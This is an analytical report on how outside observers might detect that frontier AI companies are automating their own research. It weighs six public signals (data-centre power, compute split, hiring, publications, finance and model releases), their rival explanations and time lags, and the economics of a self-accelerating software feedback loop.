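# Combining weak outside signals into an early warning of automated AI research

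## What outsiders are trying to detect

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development (R&D), from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build the most advanced systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already do this and intend to go much further. Outsiders want to know how far they have got, because AI systems that improve AI systems might speed up progress beyond what governments, or the companies' own staff, can follow. Most of the evidence stays inside the companies, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as what a company builds, whom it hires, and what it publishes and sells.

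### AI research and its automation

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It divides work at a frontier company roughly into two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work as a pipeline of generating and ranking ideas, designing and coding experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

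Automation along that pipeline ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of AI agents carrying out every stage. Engineering is the most automated part so far. One company employee at the CSET workshop had used internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises during training), far more than he could have built himself. But progress within engineering is uneven. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed on their own 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models.

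### The software feedback loop

Developers make AI better by using more computing power or by improving the software, meaning the model's architecture, training methods, data and surrounding tools. In a software feedback loop, AI systems improve AI software, and the improved systems do more and better AI research, without needing new chips. A company can put a better system to work on this research almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture.

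Whether such a loop speeds up or peters out depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress then slows even though the systems keep improving one another.

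If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every further doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though physical limits would intervene at some point, and nobody knows how far off they are. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

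Economists express the same race as a number, *r*: how many times the software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort spent on it. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These estimates are only suggestive, because the 90% interval extends below 1 for two of the three areas. They also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to software may be due to hardware.

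Onset is when automation begins to speed up AI progress in a self-sustaining way. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a testable version of this idea ("recursive self-improvement", or RSI, is an older and looser name for the feedback loop). Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training compute. In their model, this happens if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmark results, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using the gains engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived and is probably rising. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, so analysts should not read much into the gap between the two figures.

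### Three states, two quantities

For the purposes of outside monitoring, a company can be in one of three states:

- Tool use: AI assists researchers, who still do the work.
- Automated but steady: AI does much of the work, and the pace of progress is unchanged.
- Self-accelerating: the feedback loop is running, strongly enough that each round of improvement hastens the next.

The states depend on two quantities that people often confuse, the share of research that AI does and the speed at which AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two by calling R&D "automatable" when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They note that a company could reach that stage without self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

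Progress can also speed up long before AI does everything. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, faulted the argument in an Anthropic risk report for missing this possibility. Six months later there was a likely case. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its researchers spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data and interviews. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025 and that most of the speed-up was due to AI. Yet human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

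That case does not fit neatly into any of the three states. Progress was no longer steady, but a doubled pace is not yet onset, because a company could double its pace once and then hold it. An observer who sees only the higher pace cannot tell whether it is a one-time increase or the start of continued acceleration until the pace either rises again or holds.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. It traced the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times faster than those of other models. A new training method can therefore produce the same bend in a public chart that an outsider would expect from the feedback loop.

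### Where automation could lead

People at the CSET workshop kept talking past one another because they carried different pictures of how automation unfolds. Toner and colleagues describe four.

In the explosion, AI takes over a growing share of research, and the boost over human-only work climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and then a thousandfold. Progress is so fast that bottlenecks don't last long. Human involvement in the research and understanding of it drop towards zero.

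The fizzle starts the same way, with AI doing more and more of the work. But the research yields too little, relative to the computing power and other inputs it uses, to keep the gains compounding. Capabilities level off fairly early, as in the slowing version of the toy model.

The third picture is based on Amdahl's law from computer science. Under this law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 for coding and running experiments and 20 for deciding what to try. If AI cuts the 80 days to 8, the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI cut them to zero, the project would still take 20 days, so the speedup can't exceed five times.

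In the expanding pie scenario, each time AI takes over a task, human researchers find that further progress requires a new contribution that AI cannot yet make. People stay central to progress, even though it may be very rapid.

Only the explosion keeps a company in the self-accelerating state for long, and it may be hard to identify early on. In one fizzle that Forethought describes, software doubles in the first month after full automation, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. AI capacity still grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year. That is perhaps comparable to what the best systems now gain in a year, including gains from new hardware and extra spending. Outsiders could therefore mistake such a fizzle for ordinary progress.

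More data may not settle whether AI progress will be rapid or reach a plateau. Toner and colleagues report, as a key finding of the workshop, that people on both sides hold assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. Their example is the trouble AI models had operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tooling and predict that performance will jump as soon as the tools improve. Similarly, when people who expect fast progress point to the rising share of tasks that AI can do, sceptics answer that those tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only brings the next slowdown closer.

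Evidence published since the July 2025 workshop has changed some people's minds about the current pace of AI R&D, but the dispute over what might stop the acceleration is largely unchanged. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November findings shifted many readers towards shorter timelines, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign of major obstacles in the coming twelve months, but added that its understanding of them had changed several times during the work and that it had no confidence in the conclusion. If people with that much access cannot say which dynamic will prevail, outsiders should probably try only to detect which state a company is in now.

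### Why the evidence stays inside

Even that question is hard to answer from outside, partly because companies use their best systems internally before anyone else sees them. Chan and 21 co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, conclude that substantial automation could occur without external visibility. METR's access to Anthropic gave some idea of what outsiders miss. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw results for three internal models better than any the public has used. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. thezvi thinks that with public models alone, one could still have argued that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

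The rest depends on what companies disclose, which is almost entirely voluntary because the laws in force require little reporting on internal research. Toner and colleagues give reasons why these disclosures are patchy. Much of the relevant information takes a lot of work to collect, and companies have little incentive to do it. How a company uses its own models in its research may be a trade secret. Companies can also choose what to disclose based on how investors might react.

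Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most developers, but much of the evidence still doesn't reach the public. In August 2026 its public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. When METR published its own assessment in November, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other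 developers how to go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The defence is reasonable, but the public has to take METR's conclusion on trust.

Even the information companies do publish may be weak evidence. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

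### Leading and lagging signals

A signal is something outsiders can observe about a company that depends partly on how automated its research is. A leading signal moves before the level of automation changes, and a lagging signal moves after. The lag is the time between a change in automation and when an outside analyst can see it in the signal.

Benchmarks of AI research skill can give early warning, because a system must be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. But they measure tidy tasks under conditions unlike real work. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas or setting research strategy, so data on those skills might appear only shortly before full automation. Signs of what a company is actually doing reflect real use but tend to lag behind it. For example, a company could sideline its researchers well before its hiring and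 firing patterns change. In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties begin by using public sources to estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power among uses.

An outsider without any special access can follow six kinds of signal:

- power, meaning the electricity that a company's data centres can draw
- serving capacity, the computing power it uses to answer customers' requests
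- hiring, including which research jobs it advertises and which it stops advertising
- publications by its researchers
- finance, from revenue to spending on research
- releases of new models

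## Six outside signals and their rival explanations

A company that doubles its data-centre space may be making room for research agents or serving more customers. All six signals have this ambiguity. To use one, an analyst has to know how automation would change it, how well anyone can measure it, and what else would change it the same way. The most common rival explanation is ordinary growth, because the frontier companies have been expanding almost everything at once.

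### Data-centre power

Electricity limits how many chips a company can use, and therefore how many automated researchers it could run. Heavy electricity use is also hard to hide, because a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs permits, a grid connection and large cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph the construction.

Epoch AI used satellite images to help estimate what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5. It combined its analysis of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, with a third-party estimate, and estimated that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Even for a single site, the high estimate was two and a half times the low one.

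Estimates for whole companies are harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers. It starts from any power capacity a developer has disclosed, adds financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of large data centres, and converts the total into the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over several years: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over those two years its electrical capacity grew more than ninefold, while its computing power grew about seventeenfold because newer chips do more with each watt. An estimate based only on electricity would have understated the growth in computing power by nearly half.

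Automating research would give a company a reason to buy more computing power, since every extra chip could run more research. But OpenAI also has around a billion users to serve, and the whole market has been growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A company's computing power may not rise faster when the feedback loop starts, because the loop doesn't depend on new chips. In its first months of self-acceleration, the company would still be using data centres it had planned long before.

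Outsiders also have trouble telling who is using a building. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers, while Google and Meta own enormous fleets and give their frontier AI labs only part of them. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ran from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. DeepMind could have doubled its compute within that range without outsiders knowing.

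Power is more useful for interpreting other signals. If a company's models start to improve much faster while its computing power grows at the old rate, more hardware is an unlikely explanation.

### Serving capacity

A chip running a research agent can't answer a customer's request at the same time. So a company that hands more research to AI has to find more chips, use its existing ones better or take some from customers.

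Chan and colleagues propose tracking how companies divide their compute among training, experiments, serving customers and running models for their own staff. A shift towards internal use would suggest automation, especially if internal use grew faster than serving. Comparing the two helps rule out ordinary growth, which would increase both.

Outsiders can estimate a cruder version of this split from reported spending. For 2024, Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that September. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute, and combined this with training because outsiders didn't know how OpenAI distinguished the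 two. By this estimate, R&D took nearly three quarters of the compute budget.

The accounting assumption makes little difference. R&D's share would be 69% if OpenAI had not spread the cost at all, and 77% if it had spread it over three years. The source documents are a bigger worry, because they relied on forecasts for the last quarter of the year and probably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

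Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving in 2025. Research's share therefore fell from about three quarters to half while researchers were handing more of their work to AI. If OpenAI had been moving chips from customers to research agents, the share should have risen. Customer growth is the most likely reason it fell. Research spending still rose, from $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 budget at around $17 billion and research's half at about $8 billion.

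A bigger problem is that research agents could multiply without visibly changing the split. Epoch AI estimates that the training runs for released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. An outsider who sees only the R&D total can't tell whether people or agents designed those experiments.

OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and its researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than the humans.

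Even so, this may be a small part of the budget. Suppose OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who each used an average of $2,000 of agents a day. At customer prices, that would be about $1.5 billion a year, or 3% of the $50 billion, and OpenAI's own cost would be lower. But Epoch AI found that agent spending by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. Four more doublings would raise the 3% to nearly half of the budget. Unless the growth slows soon, agents will start to take chips from other uses, and only then would the split between research and serving become informative.

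Customers can run short of capacity even if no AI research has been automated. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens (the units of text that models read and write) appeared in May 2026 to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. A company that limits its customers' use may therefore be unable to keep up with demand. Conversely, better hardware might let a company give customers a smaller share of its chips and still serve more customers. Epoch AI estimated in November that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6 times.

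### Hiring and headcount

Even the direction of the hiring signal is in dispute. Chan and colleagues read a falling number of researchers as a sign of automation, because a few people with good AI tools could do work that used to take many. But Toner and colleagues warn that companies may sideline researchers before they change their hiring, in which case a stable headcount would not show that people are still doing the research.

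Chan and colleagues also accept that headcount could stay high, or even rise, until automation is nearly complete. As long as AI can't do everything, the remaining human tasks limit how fast research can go, and the people who can do them become more valuable. A company might then hire more researchers because AI has automated so much of the work around them. Rising headcount is therefore compatible with both tool use and heavy automation. A steep fall would be stronger evidence of heavy automation, but it might come only when automation is nearly complete, and a funding squeeze or a change of strategy could also cause one.

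The mix of jobs at a company may be a more useful signal than total headcount. Toner and colleagues suggest that if a company lays off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists, its managers might expect AI to take over engineering soon but not the choice of what to study. Chan and colleagues also suggest checking whether the gap between the most and least productive researchers is widening, since strong AI tools may help some people much more than others. Outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, but they can't see the pay, compute budgets and code contributions that would reveal such a gap.

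Job advertisements are easier to get. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), published by Epoch AI, covers the open roles at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles were the largest category at both, and over a year their share had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

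The number of research jobs behind these percentages is small. OpenAI had 21 openings related to its own chips, which the analysis puts at 3% of its listed roles. That implies about 700 openings in all and around 50 in research. With so few research openings, one new team or cancelled project could noticeably change the research share.

The research share of job advertisements can also fall when research hiring hasn't changed. If a company advertises 100 jobs, 15 of them in research, and then adds 50 sales jobs, the share drops from 15% to 10%. An analyst should therefore follow the number of research openings, preferably by level of seniority. Even those counts are rough. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single advertisement for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that outsiders can't tell from it how many people already work on the team.

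Anthropic was advertising jobs on a team that builds reinforcement-learning environments and on another that builds long, realistic settings for training agents. AI can already do part of this work, as participants heard at the CSET workshop. Perhaps the work still needs people, or perhaps automation has made so much more of it worthwhile that companies need extra staff to direct it, as in the expanding pie scenario. A change in what these advertisements ask for, such as from building environments to supervising agents that build them, would be better evidence than a change in their number.

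### Publications and code releases

If AI did more of a company's research, the company could publish more papers and code with the same staff, or it could publish less because its best methods would be worth more as secrets. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

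It may be better to look at how much AI contributed to each paper. Epoch AI counts how many preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using AI. In mathematics, the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% acknowledged using a large language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised AI tools. For research inside AI companies, Toner and colleagues suggest a similar test that measures the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. Outsiders could try to apply this test to the papers companies publish.

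The sixfold rise in the maths figures over four months can't come from one company automating its research. Mathematicians probably gained access to better models, and some may have started to acknowledge help that they would earlier have left out. The same changes would affect papers by AI companies, so an analyst would have to show that AI's role was growing faster in a company's papers than in comparable university papers. Even then, the analyst would see only the research that the company chose to publish.

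Code has similar problems as a signal. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. But they also cite a survey in which 47% of software developers used AI tools daily, so companies that do no AI research could report high figures too. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research either. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed developers down in some cases.

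Better labelling could make public code more useful as a signal. According to Chan and colleagues, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed a standard for marking which parts of a program AI wrote. If AI companies used such labels in the code they release, outsiders could measure how much of it people still write. They would still learn little about the private code used to train new models, which matters most.

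### Finance and the capital share

As AI takes over research, a company should spend relatively more on computing and less on people. Chan and colleagues propose to measure this with the capital share of AI R&D spending:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total spending includes labour, compute and other costs. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers. It could also mean that the company is paying for larger training runs, that compute has become more expensive, or that the company is wasting some of its compute.

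These explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on research compute and $1 billion on research staff, with no other costs. Its capital share is 83%. If it doubles its compute to run larger training runs and keeps its staff, the share rises to 91%. If it instead replaces half its staff with agents that cost the same, compute rises to $5.5 billion, staff costs fall to $0.5 billion, and the share rises to 92%. The share is almost the same in both cases, although the company automated research work only in the second.

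The measure also can't change much, because frontier research already uses a lot of compute. Chan and colleagues suggest combining it with a breakdown of how companies use their compute, which would help separate spending on training from spending on running agents. Companies could do this easily, but outsiders rarely have either number.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, which gave outsiders a closer look at its finances. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, almost four times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier. But The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that this spending fell from 201% to 55% of revenue,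 because revenue had grown much faster.

Neither percentage is a capital share. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists cloud fees, data centres, equipment leases and energy among the costs, and these pay for serving customers as well as research. Compute as a share of revenue also depends heavily on sales, so a new product that sells well would lower it whether or not AI was doing the company's research.

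Spending commitments reflect a company's expectations more than its present state. The Indian Express, citing a New York Times tally, puts Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the next decade, although some depend on conditions. Anthropic has to book much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. A company expecting fast customer growth would sign similar contracts to one expecting to fill its data centres with automated researchers.

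The text of a prospectus can reveal more about a company's intentions than its financial accounts do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. This is good evidence that Anthropic is trying to automate its research but poor evidence of how far it has got, since a company would describe the same plan to investors in any of the three states.

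### Model releases

Of the six signals, only releases bear directly on the pace of progress. If the feedback loop were running, a company should be able to release better models sooner, or make larger jumps between them, and progress should keep speeding up.

Anyone can test a public model. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on its capabilities index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A record overall score may come partly from skills that matter less for building AI. An analyst should therefore also follow the software engineering score, since engineering is the most automated part of AI research.

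Chan and colleagues propose another measure of the pace, the yearly drop in compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If this year's developers can reach last year's score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Large gains year after year would be one expected result of automation.

But ordinary spending can produce some of the same gains, because some software improvements work better at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with a small amount of compute, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more. A company that had only bought more chips could therefore appear to have much better software. New training methods, such as those behind reasoning models, are another possible explanation.

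The bigger difficulty is that companies don't release everything they have. Toner and colleagues list the gap between a company's internal and public models as an indicator. They mark it as one that looks especially feasible to collect now, but not as one of the most valuable. A company knows when its staff and its customers each began using a model, so it could disclose both dates. They expect a company might keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research became important to its competitive position.

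Without disclosure, outsiders have to guess when a lab's staff started using an unreleased model. OpenAI published a chart of how much its median researcher spent on agents each day. According to Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, spending stayed around $150 to $165 into July 2026 and then climbed steeply to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff got access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. He was writing on 6 September, after the release, so if he is right, staff had the model for about six weeks at most before it was released. Other changes, such as better agent software or a new policy on usage, could also explain the jump.

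Interviews with researchers suggest that such gaps could grow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Views were more divided on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

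The most common reason the researchers gave for keeping such models internal, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing them would help competitors. Limited compute came up in 10. One participant thought $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so using it for customers would be a waste. Security came up in six, including the risk that others would copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Factors against keeping models internal included the need to earn revenue and satisfy investors, which came up in 10 interviews, and government intervention, which came up in seven. One startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because companies need to raise billions of dollars every year and holding a model back is expensive.

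These are informed opinions from a small group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, and they found 10 of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. People who had thought a lot about AI automating research were probably more likely to agree. The interviews took place before most of the progress of 2026, so outsiders can't learn from them what companies do now.

A company may also hold back a model for reasons unrelated to research automation. Field and colleagues recall that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. That is several times the gap that Willison suspects for Astra, even though AI was doing far less of OpenAI's research at the time. Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus, according to The Indian Express, that it had put off training a powerful new model because of security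 concerns.

The time between internal use and release may also be the wrong thing to measure. One of the interviewed researchers expected companies to train a large model, keep it internal, and sell smaller models that had learned from it. Customers would then get new models regularly, but never the best one. In that case, the right measure would be the difference in ability between the company's best model and its best public one.

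### Which signals separate the states

Most of the six signals depend on how much research AI does, not on how fast AI improves. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which this would mislead an observer. AI might do almost every research task while people still set the direction, so measures of automation would be high but progress would be no faster than before. If AI then took over setting the direction, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures hardly changed.

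Headcount, the capital share and the split between research and serving therefore can't reliably separate "automated but steady" from "self-accelerating". They may help with the earlier boundary, between tool use and heavy automation. The best of them would be the share of compute that a company uses to run agents for its own staff, but so far outsiders have had only what companies choose to publish about it. Power and publications are weak signals at both boundaries because they would look much the same in all three states.

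Only the pace of releases can distinguish the steady state from the self-accelerating one, and only after an analyst has allowed for growth in compute. The pace has to keep rising over several releases rather than jump once. This test fails if a company keeps its best models to itself. A growing gap between the abilities of its internal and public models would then be a warning sign, but a company in the steady state has many of the same reasons to hold models back.

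| Signal | Tool use | Automated but steady | Self-accelerating | Strongest rival cause | Rough strength (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power | Rises with the market | Rises, perhaps faster | Little extra change at first | Customer growth | Weak |
| Serving capacity, as a share of compute | Follows customer demand | Flat or falling as agents use more chips | Falls, unless revenue matters more | Customer growth or a chip shortage | Moderate for spotting automation, weak for acceleration |
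| Research hiring | Rises | Rises or falls, with fewer junior engineers | Falls, possibly late | Funding and changes of strategy | Weak |
| Publications and code | More AI help acknowledged | AI credited with more of the work | Either a surge or silence | Wider use of AI everywhere, and trade secrecy | Weak |
| Capital share of research spending | Rises slowly | Rises | Rises towards 100% | Larger training runs | Weak |
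| Pace of model releases | On trend | On trend | Above trend and still rising, unless the company withholds models | New training methods and more compute | Moderate |
| Gap between internal and public models | Depends on testing before release | May widen | Widens, especially in ability | Safety testing and security delays | Weak without disclosure |

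## How late the signals arrive compared with the feedback loop

The pace of model releases is the best outside evidence of a feedback loop, but that evidence could come too late to be useful. If research at a company began to speed up in January and outsiders first saw signs of it in June, the company's models could have improved a great deal in those five months. How much they improved would depend on the speed of the loop, which researchers can estimate only from simple mathematical models and incomplete historical data.

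### Where the delay comes from

The lag in an outside signal has five steps. Something changes inside the company, for example when agents take over running its experiments. The change then affects something outsiders can see, such as the research jobs the company advertises. Someone records that effect in a filing, a satellite image or a saved copy of a jobs page. The record becomes public, and finally an analyst works out what it means.

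The slowest step differs from signal to signal. A company could move chips from customers to research agents within days, but Epoch AI did not publish its estimate of how OpenAI divided its 2024 compute until 10 October 2025. Readers would have learned of a shift made in January 2024 after 21 months, and of one made that December after nine.

For power, construction is the slow step. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Taking pictures is quicker, since Europe's free Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most places about every five days. Analysis takes longer than that because the process in Epoch AI's *Methodology* also uses permits, company disclosures and modelling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale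 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that this methodology doesn't explain how to analyse the images, so another group would have to work that out before it could check an estimate.

Inside access shortens the lag but doesn't remove it, because careful analysis still takes weeks. In May, METR published its report covering February and March 2026, and its researchers spent eleven weeks on the assessment of Anthropic that came out in November.

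### Lags of the six signals

Financial signals have the most predictable schedule. US-listed companies have usually had 40 to 45 days after the end of a quarter to file a report. If an analyst needs two weeks to read it, they would learn of a change that happened on the last day of the quarter about two months later, and of one that happened on the first day about five months later. Private companies have no such deadline. Anthropic's prospectus covered the first half of 2026 and appeared on 26 October, nearly four months after the period ended and nearly ten months after it began.

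The lag for releases depends on how long a company uses a model internally first. Willison guessed six weeks at most for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. If releases come every two to four months, an analyst who needs two more to confirm a change of pace would wait another four to eight months.

The other lags are harder to estimate. Job advertisements are public the day a company posts them, but managers may take months to change their hiring plans after agents take over some of the work. Researchers need time to write up results and get them approved. CSET, a think tank, took six months to publish its report on the July 2025 workshop, and companies have more reasons to delay.

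| Signal | Slowest step | Total lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, first construction work | Choosing a site and getting permits | 6–12 months | Estimate (judgement) |
| Power, new capacity running | Building the site | 1–4 years | Observed building times, plus an estimate for analysis |
| Serving capacity, limits on customers | Noticing and confirming a pattern | 1–2 months | Estimate (judgement) |
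| Serving capacity, share of compute | Waiting for financial data | 9–21 months | Observed for OpenAI's 2024 compute |
| Hiring | Managers changing their plans | 4–13 months | Estimate (judgement) |
| Publications | Writing up and approval | 4–12 months | Estimate (judgement) |
| Finance, listed company | Waiting for the quarter to end | 2–5 months | Filing deadlines, plus an estimate for analysis |
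| Finance, Anthropic's prospectus | Waiting for the company to publish | 4–10 months | Observed |
| Releases, one better model | Testing before release | 2–7 months | Estimate from two OpenAI models |
| Releases, a change of pace | Waiting for more releases | 6–14 months | Estimate (judgement) |

Statistical models can correct for some late data by estimating what it will probably show, but they can't do much about a change that has not yet affected any signal.

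### How fast the loop could run

In their September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The estimate assumes that *r*, the returns to research effort, stays near its central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and that nothing else limits progress.

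The supplementary material gives the working. It starts from an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much more progress a larger workforce makes at any one time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort are *r* = λ/β. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers the same chips can run. The growth rate of software quality, *g*, is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

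Writing *k* for λ − β, a 1% rise in software quality raises the pace by *k*%. Better software therefore speeds up the growth that produces the next improvement, and solving the equation gives a curve:

g(t) = g0 / (1 − k·g0·t)

Here *g0* is the pace at full automation and *t* is the time since then. When *r* is above 1, *k* is positive, so the denominator shrinks and the pace climbs. When *r* is below 1, *k* is negative and the pace falls.

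Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *k* is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate for training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, for a total of 17 months. The curve also gives 17 months, with k·g0 at about 0.63 a year. Fitting the curve to their rounded figure of 18 months, or 1.5 years, gives a k·g0 of 0.6 a year, because 1 − 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.1.

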